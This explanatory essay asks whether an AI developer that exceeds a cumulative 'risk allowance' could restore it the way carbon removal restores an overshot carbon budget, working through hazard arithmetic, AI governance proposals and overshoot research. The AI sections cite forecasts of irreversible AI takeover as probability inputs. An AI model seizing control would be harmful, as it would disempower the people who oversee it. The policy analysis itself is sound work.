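# Carbon budget overshoot and removal as a model for restoring an AI risk allowance

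## Carbon budgets and AI risk allowances

A carbon budget is the total net carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping global warming below a stated limit with a stated probability. In some climate scenarios, emissions exceed the budget and the total is later brought back down through carbon dioxide removal, which is human activity that takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it durably. Writers on AI governance have proposed a similar limit called a risk allowance, the highest total probability of catastrophe that a developer, a programme or a society may incur. Can a developer that has exceeded its allowance restore it by showing that its systems have become safer, as removal would restore an exceeded carbon budget?

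### The carbon budget

Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so a limit on temperature implies a limit on total emissions. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, the newest annual update of key climate measurements, use a central value of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Human activity had caused 1.24°C of warming on average over 2016–2025, and they expect pollutants other than carbon dioxide to add another 0.10°C. Under a 1.5°C limit, that leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide, or around 360 billion tonnes counted from the middle of that period. People had emitted 213 billion of those tonnes by the end of 2025, and the calculation sets aside 7 billion more for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. That leaves 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for a 50 percent chance of staying below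 1.5°C (the steps are rounded, so they do not sum exactly).

Better odds require a smaller budget. The budget is 80 billion tonnes for a 67 percent chance and 30 billion for an 83 percent chance. At the 2025 emissions rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, the 130 billion tonne budget would last a little over three years, and the 30 billion tonne budget less than one. These probabilities account only for uncertainty about how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. Success or failure in cutting other pollutants could move the budget by around 200 billion tonnes either way, which is more than the full 130 billion.

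The estimate of the remaining budget can also change without carbon entering or leaving the air. It was also 130 billion tonnes a year earlier, although another 42 billion tonnes were emitted in between. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. This re-estimation corrected the figure for what had already happened and removed no carbon. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published in November, gives a higher remainder of 150 billion tonnes, but it belongs to a separate series. That series stood at 170 billion in the previous edition, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026).

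If emissions exceed the budget, the world is committed to passing the warming limit even if emissions stop at once. Getting back under the limit then takes net-negative emissions, meaning that people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. This assumes that a tonne removed cools the planet about as much as a tonne emitted warms it. Forster and colleagues think this is likely to hold for small overruns but is less reliable for large ones.

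### Proposals for an AI risk allowance

Some AI safety researchers already describe risk limits as budgets. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers adopt methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each developer would first set a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. When the tolerance is a number, it works as a "budget" that developers may "spend" in building models. A company that cares most about coding ability would assign a larger share of its budget to the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. If its safeguards could not keep risk within the tolerance, it would have to halt development until they could. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the number through a democratic process, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. In February 2025 they found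 no AI developer that had explicitly set one.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives an example rule that a company must incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. Outside assessors with the same access to the company as its employees would estimate the risk of its operations over a coming period, and the regulator would use a weighted average of their estimates. The assessors have to estimate risk in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure.

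The group based the 1 percent figure on what it thought achievable. It considers the period from when AI fully automates coding to when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As an example, it supposes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. It guesses that the limits could lower this chance to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Dividing the 40 percent among three leading companies, and then over the months, gives each company roughly 1 percent per month.

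The AI Futures Project does not state how many months it divided by. Dividing by 18 reproduces its figure, at about 0.95 percent, if the 40 percent is first converted into a cumulative hazard of 0.51 by the method explained below. But limits that slow development would presumably lengthen the period. With a year's delay, the period would be 30 months, and the same calculation gives less than 0.6 percent. The group also expects less risk in the early months than in the later ones, so it would set the monthly maximum above the average.

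All of these numbers are huge by the standards of other industries, as the group points out. The aviation rule allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A one percent monthly risk of permanently disempowering humanity, spread evenly over the hours, is nearly 14,000 times that.

No government enforces an allowance of this kind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of the monthly cap, still treated it as a proposal in November.

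### Earlier comparisons with carbon

People had compared AI risk to carbon before these proposals. *Risk Contracts*, a post from about 2016 on the forum LessWrong, suggested tradeable contracts for dangers to humanity, modelled on carbon dioxide permits. Under its example rules, the holder starts with a budget of five chances in a trillion of destroying the world. The holder subtracts the probability that each action destroys the world, and passes on part of the remainder when creating any new intelligent agent.

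One reader replied that carbon dioxide is easy to measure and its effects are roughly linear, while nobody can measure the probability of the world ending. The post's author answered that upper bounds are enough, and gave the example of rocket engineers, who calculate failure rates to decide how many backup components to fit. Another reader mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed even though its models had estimated its risk as low.

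*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* discusses the comparison at greater length. It is a page of the Delegation Risk Framework, a website about limiting the harm that can come from delegating work to AI systems. Ozzie Gooen wrote most of the site in a few days with substantial help from the AI model Claude, and in *About This Site* calls it exploratory and warns that some details may be wrong. Gooen considers how to divide a fixed total. Countries might get shares of the carbon budget according to their past emissions, or equally per person, and AI developers might get shares of a risk budget by similar rules and trade them. Gooen also considers offsets, where a developer pays for safety measures elsewhere, and asks whether those measures would have happened anyway. The page proposes only penalties for overruns and does not discuss whether a developer could earn the excess back.

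Gooen, like the LessWrong reader, sees measurement as the weak point of the comparison. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes much further, arguing that human extinction through AI is too unlike any past event for its odds to be drawn from the record, and that numerical estimates therefore lack the justification policy needs. A carbon budget also rests on estimates, but the emissions that count against it are measured in tonnes. With AI, the estimate of risk already run is as much a judgement as the limit itself, and a company under pressure has a strong incentive to understate it. This is a serious obstacle to enforcing an allowance, but it does not settle whether a spent allowance could be restored, because that question would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers.

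### Hazard and cumulative hazard

*Risk Contracts* also contained an arithmetical error, which a reader pointed out using Russian roulette. Each round with a six-chambered revolver carries a one-in-six chance of death. If a player subtracts one sixth from a budget for every round, seven rounds use up seven sixths, which is more than certainty. The true probability of dying within seven rounds is 1 − (5/6)^7, or 72 percent. The author replied that the error is negligible for tiny probabilities, which is true for chances in a trillion but not for the 40 and 75 percent that AI forecasters are discussing.

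Hazards avoid the problem because they do add up. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative hazard, written H, is the hazard added up over time. To get from H to a probability, cut the period into short intervals. The chance of coming through one interval safely is 1 minus the hazard times the interval's length. Coming through the whole period means coming through every interval, so these chances multiply, and as the intervals shrink the product approaches e^(−H). The probability of catastrophe is therefore

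P = 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. A 75 percent probability corresponds to H = 1.386. Each of the roulette player's rounds adds 0.182 to H, so seven rounds give H = 1.28 and a probability of 72 percent.

As a running example, suppose a regulator grants an AI programme a 10 percent risk allowance for its whole life, from its first dangerous model until the danger has passed. In cumulative hazard, the allowance is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. A programme with a steady hazard of 0.005 a month uses up the allowance in 21 months. At 0.01 a month, the allowance lasts ten and a half months, so after a year the programme's cumulative hazard is 0.12, about 0.015 over the limit.

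Real hazards are unlikely to be steady, since danger comes both from operating a model and from moving to a stronger one. Gan fits a scenario to the AI Futures Project's judgements in which the monthly hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 over 18 months. The running case's allowance would last 22 months at the initial rate but less than three days at the final one. These figures come from the group's guesses, not measurements, but they show how little warning a regulator might have before an overrun.

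### Caps on the rate and caps on the total

The AI Futures Project's 1 percent is a cap on the rate of risk, so the total risk also depends on how long companies run at that rate. If three companies each run a hazard of 0.01 a month, the probability of catastrophe reaches 42 percent after 18 months and 59 percent after 30. Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for all companies together, which over 30 months guarantees only that the probability stays below about 77 percent. Under the policies Gan designs to meet the ceiling, the simulated risk is between 2 and 8 percent, because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. Gan observes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly.

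A cap on total risk can be used up for good, while a monthly cap resets each month. Under a monthly cap, a company that takes little risk in March gets no extra room in April, and one that breaches the cap in March may face a penalty but doesn't have to make up the excess later. Under a cap on the total, March's hazard reduces what remains for every later month, and a programme that has exceeded the limit is still over it in April however carefully it behaves. Climate policy has the same two instruments in a yearly emissions limit and a carbon budget. They are easy to confuse in AI policy because the word "budget" covers both. Campos and colleagues speak of spending, yet prefer to express a tolerance that resets with each unit of time, such as no more than a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

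In the comments on *Risk Contracts*, the reader who raised the revolver example argued that a risk budget replenishes by itself, because someone who takes a risk on Friday and is unharmed on Saturday has a whole future to risk again. "Not at all," the author replied, since the charge is for the risk taken, whatever the outcome. The programme that has run a 12 percent risk and survived would get a fresh 10 percent budget on the reader's view, but would still be over its limit on the author's.

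## How climate scenarios exceed a carbon budget and return

A carbon budget caps total net emissions over time, so an overrun in one decade carries over into every later one unless net-negative emissions bring the total back down. An overshoot is a period above the temperature limit that is meant to be temporary.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every government promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement leaves room for a temporary overshoot. Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, read it to mean that if warming passes 1.5°C for a time, bringing it back down is part of meeting the goal.

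### The stages of an overshoot pathway

In the early decades of an overshoot pathway, people cut emissions but still emit more carbon dioxide than they remove. The cumulative total keeps growing and the planet keeps warming, though more slowly. Peak warming depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide people emit before they reach net zero, when removals match emissions, and also on how far they cut methane and other pollutants.

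Warming peaks at around net zero and then stays roughly level because two effects nearly cancel. The oceans are still adjusting to past emissions, which warms the surface, while oceans and land keep absorbing carbon dioxide from the air, which cools it.

Lowering the cumulative total takes net-negative emissions, which means removing more carbon dioxide than is emitted. If the world emits 5 billion tonnes a year and removes 5 billion, the total holds steady. If it removes 8 billion, the total falls by 3 billion a year. By the time emissions become net-negative, removal has been running for decades to offset emissions that are very hard to eliminate, such as those from cement and aviation. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026), an independent scientific assessment, attributes at least 80 percent of the effort of reaching net zero to emission cuts and the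 rest to removal.

Schleussner and colleagues looked at scenarios in which emissions of all greenhouse gases together reach net zero. Some methane and nitrous oxide emissions would continue, mainly from farming, so net carbon dioxide emissions must be below zero to balance them. Warming then falls slowly, by about 0.03–0.04°C per decade, so losing 0.3°C takes between 75 and 100 years.

At the start of 2026, the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C was 130 billion tonnes, and people were emitting 42 billion tonnes a year. If net emissions fell in a straight line to zero by the end of 2050, the world would use up the budget in early 2029 and emit 525 billion tonnes in all, 395 billion more than the budget. That excess would add about 0.18°C, for a peak of roughly 1.7°C. To return to 1.5°C, people would have to remove about 395 billion tonnes from the air, plus enough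 to offset whatever they were still emitting.

### Limited and high overshoot

In its 2022 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, grouped emission pathways by the warming they lead to. Warming exceeds 1.5°C by up to about 0.1°C under "limited overshoot", and by more than 0.1°C and up to 0.3°C under "high overshoot". These figures are medians, so the same emissions have about an even chance of causing more warming. Schleussner and colleagues object that the categories give the impression that overshoot will almost certainly be limited to a few tenths of a degree, when much higher warming remains possible.

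Limited overshoot of 1.5°C is no longer achievable. *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), from the European research collaboration JPI Climate, puts the lowest attainable peak at around 1.7°C with a 50 percent likelihood. In every pathway that scientists currently assess, warming exceeds 1.5°C at least temporarily.

According to Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5°C and must now remove carbon*, *Limiting Overshoot*, published on 2 September 2026, was the first UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report to treat staying below 1.5°C of warming as impossible. Earlier reports had called it unlikely. UNEP expects warming to pass 1.5°C within a few years. IIASA, an international research institute in Austria where several of the report's authors work, gives the most optimistic peak as 1.8°C and says most other scenarios peak above 2°C. UNEP recommends a course it calls "overshoot, peak and decline",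 but says this is "by no means an acceptable or preferred pathway". Debra Roberts, a co-author of the report, said in the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026) that governments' ambition would determine "whether overshoot lasts for decades or lasts for millennia".

UNEP followed this in October with its annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares government pledges with what the temperature goals require. The executive summary is available in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), an environmental news blog post. The report's lowest remaining overshoot scenario has a 66 percent chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50 percent chance of a return to 1.5°C by 2100. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero and temperature peaks at about the same time, around 2050.

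Governments are not on that course. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the scenario requires cutting emissions of all greenhouse gases by 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. Current pledges, if carried out in full, would cut them by 5–8 percent and 11–15 percent. In a thread summarising the report, Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to it, gives warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.1°C if governments meet every pledge and net-zero target.

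Rogelj also warned against misreading the gap between pledges and requirements in 2035. It is 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent when measured against the new scenario, but would have been 25 billion against the previous year's. The gap shrank because UNEP had to adopt a worse benchmark after the lowest possible peak in warming rose from about 1.6°C to 1.7–1.8°C.

### The return in tonnes and years

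If 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by 0.45°C, then about 220 billion tonnes warm it by 0.1°C. IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* gives the rule of thumb that reversing each 0.1°C means permanently storing about five years' worth of current global emissions, which is nearly the same amount.

A return from 1.8°C to 1.5°C therefore takes about 660 billion tonnes of net removal, equal to almost 16 years of emissions at the 2025 rate. At a net rate of 10 billion tonnes a year, this would take 66 years, so if warming peaked in 2050, it would return to 1.5°C in 2116. Finishing by 2100 would require removing about 13 billion tonnes a year net, starting at the peak with no time to build up. The table gives the same calculation for other peaks and rates.

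| Peak warming | Net removal needed to return to 1.5°C | Years at 5 billion tonnes a year | Years at 10 billion | Years at 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6°C | 220 billion tonnes | 44 | 22 | 11 |
| 1.7°C | 440 billion tonnes | 88 | 44 | 22 |
| 1.8°C | 660 billion tonnes | 132 | 66 | 33 |
| 2.0°C | 1,100 billion tonnes | 220 | 110 | 55 |

UNEP's own figure is lower, at roughly 320 billion tonnes of removal this century according to the summary that Desdemona Despair reposted, although the scenario peaks at 1.7–1.8°C. Much of the difference probably arises because warming has a 66 percent chance of staying within that peak but only an even chance of returning to 1.5°C. At even odds the peak is also lower, perhaps 1.7°C or a little less, so there is less warming to reverse. Further cuts in methane, which cool the planet without any carbon removal, could account for some of the rest.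 A two-in-three chance of returning to 1.5°C would require considerably more than 320 billion tonnes of removal.

UNEP doubts that carbon removal could reverse a high temperature peak. Argus Media reports UNEP's finding that even an optimistic expansion of removal would probably lower the temperature by only a few tenths of a degree by 2100. According to Eos, returning to 1.5°C this century becomes increasingly difficult if warming peaks above 1.8°C. There is therefore a limit to how far the world can exceed the budget and still expect to remove the excess, and the lowest achievable peak is already near that limit.

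### Removal today and removal needed

According to Edwards and colleagues, people currently remove 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 5 percent of what they emit. Almost all of this removal comes from conventional methods, which mostly involve forests and soils. Newer methods remove about 2 million tonnes a year, nearly all of it through biochar, a charcoal made from plant matter, and through burning plants for energy while capturing and storing the carbon dioxide.

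Output from the newer carbon removal methods is growing by 40 percent a year. At that rate, it would rise from 0.002 billion tonnes in 2025 to about 0.011 billion in 2030. The most ambitious 1.5°C scenarios need 0.07 billion tonnes from these methods in 2030, which would require output to double every year. Projects already running or under construction would supply 0.008 billion tonnes that year, and developers have built only 20 percent of their planned capacity in recent years.

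Edwards and colleagues also compared total removal in country pledges with the median in those scenarios. The pledges come to 2.5 billion tonnes a year in 2030, compared with 2.9 billion in the scenarios; 2.7 billion in 2035, compared with 3.9 billion; and 3.6 billion in 2050, compared with 8.75 billion. Companies have announced more than 5 billion tonnes a year for 2050, but Edwards and colleagues give those announcements little credence.

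These are gross removals, so they are not comparable with the 10 billion tonnes a year in the worked example. In a pathway that reaches net zero around 2050, all of that year's removal offsets leftover emissions. The net removal that cools the planet has to come afterwards, from more removal or a further fall in leftover emissions.

Cost is another obstacle. Estimates run from less than $10 to more than $1,000 a tonne, and for most methods the upper estimates exceed $200. At $200 a tonne, removing the 660 billion tonnes in the example would cost $132 trillion, or $2 trillion a year for 66 years.

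Cheap removal methods have physical limits. PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says* reports UNEP's calculation that planting trees could lower global temperature by at most a tenth of a degree, a third of the return from 1.8°C to 1.5°C. Trees and soils can also release their carbon again through fire, drought and disease, all of which become more likely as the planet warms. JIRCAS's *Limiting the Magnitude and Duration of Overshoot Beyond 1.5°C*, a summary by a Japanese agricultural research centre, lists this among UNEP's reasons for wanting strict rules on removal. Storing carbon dioxide underground is more durable, but Eos quotes UNEP's warning that merely maintaining net zero could use up the estimated storage capacity of the world's sedimentary basins by 2200. A carbon budget that depends on removal therefore also needs storage space, and net-negative emissions would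 use up that space faster.

### If the climate warms more than expected

All of these calculations use central estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Schleussner and colleagues examined how much removal the world might need if the response is stronger. They took a single emission pathway that reaches net zero in 2060. In the median case, warming peaks close to 1.5°C and the pathway requires no net-negative emissions. They ran it 2,237 times through FaIR, a simple climate model, with different settings for the behaviour of the climate and the carbon cycle each time. Together, the runs spanned the range that the IPCC considers plausible.

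In some runs, warming peaked below 1.5°C and no further removal was needed. In others, warming was above 1.5°C when emissions reached net zero and kept rising. To calculate the net removal needed to return each of these warmer runs to 1.5°C in 2100, Schleussner and colleagues divided its excess over 1.5°C in 2060 by the cooling produced by each tonne of net removal in that run. They measured this cooling by repeating the runs with net removal of 20 billion tonnes a year from 2061, a rate at which every run cooled.

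The middle half of the runs needed between 0 and 400 billion tonnes of removal, or up to 10 billion tonnes a year after 2060, and a quarter needed more. Most of the need came from runs that had already warmed strongly by 2060, but part came from warming that continued after net zero. Stopping that continued warming alone could take up to 200 billion tonnes by 2100, at the 95th percentile. Every run has the same emissions up to 2060, so all of this variation comes from uncertainty about the climate.

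Schleussner and colleagues conclude that the world needs a preventive removal capacity, held in reserve to deliver several hundred billion tonnes of net removal if warming turns out high. They think this might just be possible within sustainable limits on land, water and other resources. Keeping that reserve would leave little removal for offsetting ordinary emissions, so governments would have to cut those much faster. If a plan already relies on large-scale removal to reach net zero, that capacity is not available as a reserve. Leaving removal out of the plan entirely also carries a risk, because the technology may never be developed. If the climate response proves mild, people could use the reserve to bring the temperature down further.

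The study assumed a pathway with a median peak close to 1.5°C, and no such pathway remains. Any reserve for today's pathways has to come on top of the 320 billion tonnes that UNEP expects the return to require. Adding 400 billion in case the climate warms more than expected gives a crude total of 720 billion tonnes, or more than 14 billion a year through the second half of the century.

### Removing a tonne and emitting a tonne

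The conversion of 220 billion tonnes per 0.1°C assumes that removing carbon dioxide cools the climate as much as emitting the same amount warms it. Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues tested this in 2021 by adding and removing equal amounts of carbon dioxide in a climate model. Adding carbon dioxide raised its concentration in the air by more than removing the same amount lowered it, and the difference grew with the size of the change. Emitting carbon dioxide and later removing the same amount can therefore leave a different climate than never emitting it.

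Part of the reason is that oceans and land absorb some of the carbon dioxide that people emit. When the concentration in the air falls, they absorb less or begin to release some, which counteracts the removal.

Schleussner and colleagues leave open how much this matters for a real overshoot, because simple climate models have little suitable data on net-negative emissions to train on. They add that more complex models may miss abrupt losses of carbon from permafrost, peat and forests. If removal were, for illustration, 10 percent less effective than emission, the return from 1.8°C would take about 730 billion tonnes of removal instead of 660 billion.

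### Harms that outlast the overshoot

Even a full return to 1.5°C does not restore the climate of a world that never exceeded it. Schleussner and colleagues used two detailed Earth system models to compare regional climates in a world that stabilised and a world that overshot. In the Norwegian model, the stabilised world emitted 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon over a century and then stopped. The overshooting world emitted 2,500 billion tonnes over the same century and removed 1,000 billion over the next, so both ended with the same cumulative emissions.

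The North Atlantic and neighbouring parts of Europe nevertheless had different climates. In the overshooting world they cooled for a time, even though the planet as a whole was warmer, and later warmed again. The cause is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards and responds to warming and cooling with a long delay. In the second model, which peaked at 3°C before returning to 1.5°C, the circulation recovered about a century after the peak and became stronger than in the stabilised case. Rainfall patterns also differed in both models.

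The experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their likely size. A thousand billion tonnes of carbon is nearly 3,700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than five times the removal in the example above. The two models also disagree substantially on the details. Neither simulation includes additional meltwater from Greenland, which might prevent the Atlantic circulation from recovering.

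Sea level gives a clearer measure, because it keeps rising for centuries after warming stops. Using an earlier set of scenarios that all keep warming below 2°C, Schleussner and colleagues find that each century spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 cm to sea-level rise by 2300, on top of around 80 cm that would happen without any overshoot. At the 95th percentile, the total rise could be about three times the central estimate. Thawing permafrost and warming peatland add 0.02°C to temperature in 2300 for each century of overshoot.

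In the worked example, warming passes 1.5°C in about 2030 and falls back to it in 2116. This 86-year overshoot adds about 35 cm to sea level in 2300. The estimate is rough, and Schleussner and colleagues caution that the steady relation between an overshoot's length and its harm may depend on their scenarios, which all cool at a similar rate.

Large ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic circulation may have tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change sustains itself and cooling does not reverse it on any useful timescale. According to IIASA's summary of *Limiting Overshoot*, the likelihood of crossing them rises with both the height and the duration of the overshoot. Two pathways can therefore end the century at 1.5°C with the same cumulative emissions but carry very different risks along the way. The danger builds up with time above the limit, much as hazard builds up against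 a risk allowance. Removing carbon shortens the remaining time at risk, but if an ice sheet began to collapse at the peak, returning to 1.5°C later would not prevent the collapse.

People also suffer losses that later cooling cannot reverse. Heat during the overshoot kills some people, and damage to health, schooling and economic growth can last for generations. Low-lying islands may disappear under the sea. Much of the overshoot would occur while large parts of the world are still too poor to protect themselves well, so Schleussner and colleagues see an ethical question in how much more loss people in low-income countries should have to bear. Ecosystems may not recover either. Species abundance, deep-ocean conditions and carbon stocks on land recover later than temperature or not at all.

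The prospect of later cooling does little to help people prepare. Schleussner and colleagues calculate that an expected decline in temperature would change a decision made today only if the planner looked at least 50 years ahead, even if the climate effect were almost fully reversible. The European Union's adaptation strategy covers about three decades, and most others cover no more. A city that builds flood defences or redesigns its housing therefore has to prepare for peak warming. Sea level is an exception, because its eventual rise depends partly on how long the overshoot lasts.

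Some researchers have suggested using solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, to limit warming in the hottest decades while carbon removal catches up. Schleussner and colleagues think this "peak-shaving" relies on the same overconfidence. If the climate response or later emissions turned out worse than planned, people might have to continue both the reflection and the removal for centuries.

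### Cooling compared with staying at the peak

Returning is still worthwhile, because staying at the peak would be worse. Schleussner and colleagues compared pathways that reach net zero for all greenhouse gases, where temperatures slowly fall, with pathways that hold carbon dioxide emissions at net zero, where temperatures stay near the peak. Cooling by 0.03–0.04°C per decade avoided about 40 cm of sea-level rise by 2300 in the median case and about 1.5 metres at the 95th percentile. It also avoided a comparable share of the extra warming from permafrost and peat. The benefit is greatest for changes that take centuries, such as ice-sheet melt, because they depend on how long the planet stays warm.

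UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, told journalists that there "are no good outcomes if we remain above 1.5C" and that the world now has to approach the target from above (Al-Monitor, 2026). Schleussner and colleagues also support bringing temperatures back down, but they dispute that overshooting is another way to reach a similar climate. They are not confident that temperatures can fall on the timescales now expected, and they want governments to cut emissions as though the decline might not happen.

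They also see no reason to stop cooling at 1.5°C. In what they call enhanced protection, governments keep the peak as low as they can and then let the temperature fall gradually, with no fixed end point. One reason is that the chance of crossing irreversible thresholds may remain substantial in the long run unless warming falls below 1°C. Cooling from a peak of 1.8°C to 1°C would take about 1,760 billion tonnes of net removal, or about 176 years at 10 billion tonnes a year.

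## Does the prospect of carbon removal delay emission cuts?

Carbon removal entered climate scenarios as a back-up plan. According to Oxford University's Environmental Change Institute, a group of scientists in the early 2000s wanted it in case renewable energy and other ways of cutting emissions did not grow in time. Modellers later built overshoot and removal into the projections that governments use to set climate targets. Critics argue that the back-up plan has become a reason to cut emissions more slowly. Researchers use the term "mitigation deterrence" for cases where carbon removal, or the expectation of it, weakens or delays emission cuts.

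### The charge that removal is a gamble

Anderson and Peters (2016) published the best-known criticism in *Science*, ten months after governments adopted the Paris Agreement. They examined 76 scenarios with at least a 66 percent chance of staying below 2°C. The scenarios allowed 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes of further emissions before temperatures peaked, and many also assumed removal on a similar scale. The most common method was to burn plants for energy and store the carbon dioxide underground. Only one large demonstration facility existed, and growing the plants would take one to two times the area of India.

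If governments cut emissions more slowly because they expect removal, and removal then grows as fast as the scenarios assume, the result is a small and temporary overshoot. If removal grows more slowly, the world has neither the cuts nor the removal it planned on, and warming could approach the 4°C that people feared before the Paris Agreement. Anderson and Peters called this "an unjust and high-stakes gamble", because the heaviest losses would fall on poor communities that emit little. They also called it a moral hazard, a term from insurance for protection that encourages people to take risks. They still supported research into removal and possibly its use, but wanted governments to plan their cuts as if it would not work at scale.

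Klaus Lackner, who works on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and a large group of colleagues objected in a letter to *Science*, which Geoengineering Monitor (2016) reprinted with the reply. They wrote that the world would use up 600 billion tonnes in 15 years at the current rate, so it needed every available option. They saw no evidence that faith in removal had delayed any cuts. They thought free riding was enough to explain the delay, since each country benefits from other countries' cuts and would rather not pay for its own. Removal might suffer less from free riding, because it requires money rather than changes in behaviour. They compared removal to throwing a life preserver to a drowning person, which is worth doing even if the rescue may fail.

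Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal was more like letting someone jump into a torrent and promising a rescue with technology nobody had developed. As evidence of delay, they noted that people burn far less fossil fuel in scenarios without large-scale removal. The gap between government pledges and the Paris goals would also look much larger if removal were left out. If removal worked, governments could use it to aim for a lower temperature.

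Lackner's argument that removal is needed has grown stronger since then, because warming will now pass 1.5°C and returning to that level will take net removal. But the height of the peak still depends on cuts made before removal can grow, so the warning about the torrent still applies. The dispute over evidence remained unsettled, because Lackner's group had asked whether removal had delayed real cuts, and Anderson and Peters replied mainly with scenarios.

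### Why models favour later removal

Economists usually build these scenarios by finding the cheapest way to meet a temperature goal over the century. They apply a discount rate, which gives less weight to costs further in the future. Spending $200 to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide in 50 years counts as about $17 today at a rate of 5 percent a year, and about $122 at 1 percent. A cut that costs $50 a tonne now therefore looks more expensive than removal at the 5 percent rate, but cheaper at 1 percent. Most models also assume perfect knowledge of future technology, so they don't account for the chance that removal will fail.

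*Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2021) used a model of the global energy system to find the cheapest pathways, with and without carbon removal, that had a 66 percent chance of limiting warming to about 1.75°C in 2100. With removal available, emissions in 2030 were 28.6 billion tonnes at a 5 percent discount rate and 20.1 billion at 1 percent. Without removal, they were 12.1 billion and 10.7 billion. The discount rate matters much less without removal because there is little room to postpone emission cuts.

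Removal is appealing because it lowers the cost of meeting the goal. Over the century, the cost was 1 percent of global output with removal and about 3 percent without it. Without removal, the annual cost peaked at 5–6 percent in the mid-2030s, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that such a fast transition could hit some regions and poorer households hard.

They then gave removal a 20 percent chance of failing, with the outcome unknown until after 2030. The cheapest strategy now cut 2030 emissions to about 12 billion tonnes, around 17 billion less than when success was certain and almost as low as if removal did not exist. If emissions fell slowly and removal then failed, the model had no way to stay within the 1.75°C limit, so even a modest chance of failure justified acting early. The 2°C limit leaves more room to recover, so the extra cut could be as small as 3 billion tonnes.

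The philosopher Lenzi (2018), in *The ethics of negative emissions*, calls the substitution inside models "mitigation obstruction by design". He cites another comparison in which cuts by 2030 were 9.1 billion tonnes deeper without removal. He does not think the substitution is wrong in itself, since removal lowers the total cost of meeting the same goal, but he thinks it becomes a serious ethical problem when scenarios rely on a large overshoot and enormous amounts of removal late in the century.

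Models calculate the cheapest plan, which may differ from what governments do. Reaching even Grant and colleagues' slowest pathway would require cutting emissions by about a third between 2025 and 2030. Governments have cut emissions far less than in the scenarios that rely most on removal, so reliance on removal cannot fully explain the delay. The free riding Lackner describes probably explains much of the rest.

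### Removal counted before it exists

Removal can also weaken cuts when governments set targets for net emissions. A country that emits 100 million tonnes a year and promises to reach net emissions of 40 million by 2040 could cut its emissions to 40 million, or cut them to 60 million and plan to remove 20 million. Both plans meet the target on paper. If the removal never happens, the country emits 50 percent more under the second plan than it promised, and by then it is too late to make the missing cuts.

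Governments' pledges for 2050 already count on far more removal than people carry out today. Anderson and Peters complained that modellers usually report net emissions, which hides how much removal a scenario contains.

In *Overshoot and Recover?* (2026), the philosopher Michel Bourban argues that believing in future removal is enough to make people substitute it for emission cuts, even if nobody ever builds the machines. Governments can use the promise of removal to hide the gap between their stated goals and their policies, and individuals can use it as an excuse not to change their habits. He thinks this substitution is more likely where people are reluctant to change, where they trust technology to solve social problems, and where influential scenarios include a lot of removal.

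Bourban concedes that it is too soon to say whether this happens in practice. He cites a study of European Union climate policy that found no clear case of deterrence, though the researchers thought policymakers had already missed important chances to prevent it. He doesn't want to wait for proof, because the overshoot would be much closer by the time proof arrived.

### Removed tonnes and avoided tonnes

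A net target treats a tonne removed as cancelling a tonne emitted. Bourban doubts this, partly because stored carbon can escape and removing a tonne has a slightly smaller effect than emitting one. An emitted tonne also warms the planet while it stays in the air, so a removal in 2070 doesn't prevent the harm that an emission in 2030 causes before then.

*Beyond 'doing both'* (Markusson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the more readily people assume that emission cuts and carbon removal are interchangeable, the more they are likely to rely on removal. It criticises the common statement that the world "needs to do both". For example, Carbonfuture, a company that runs a market for removal, compares the climate to a bath and says people must turn off the tap and unplug the drain. The comparison doesn't show how much each should contribute, so a reader could conclude that removal will contribute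 the most.

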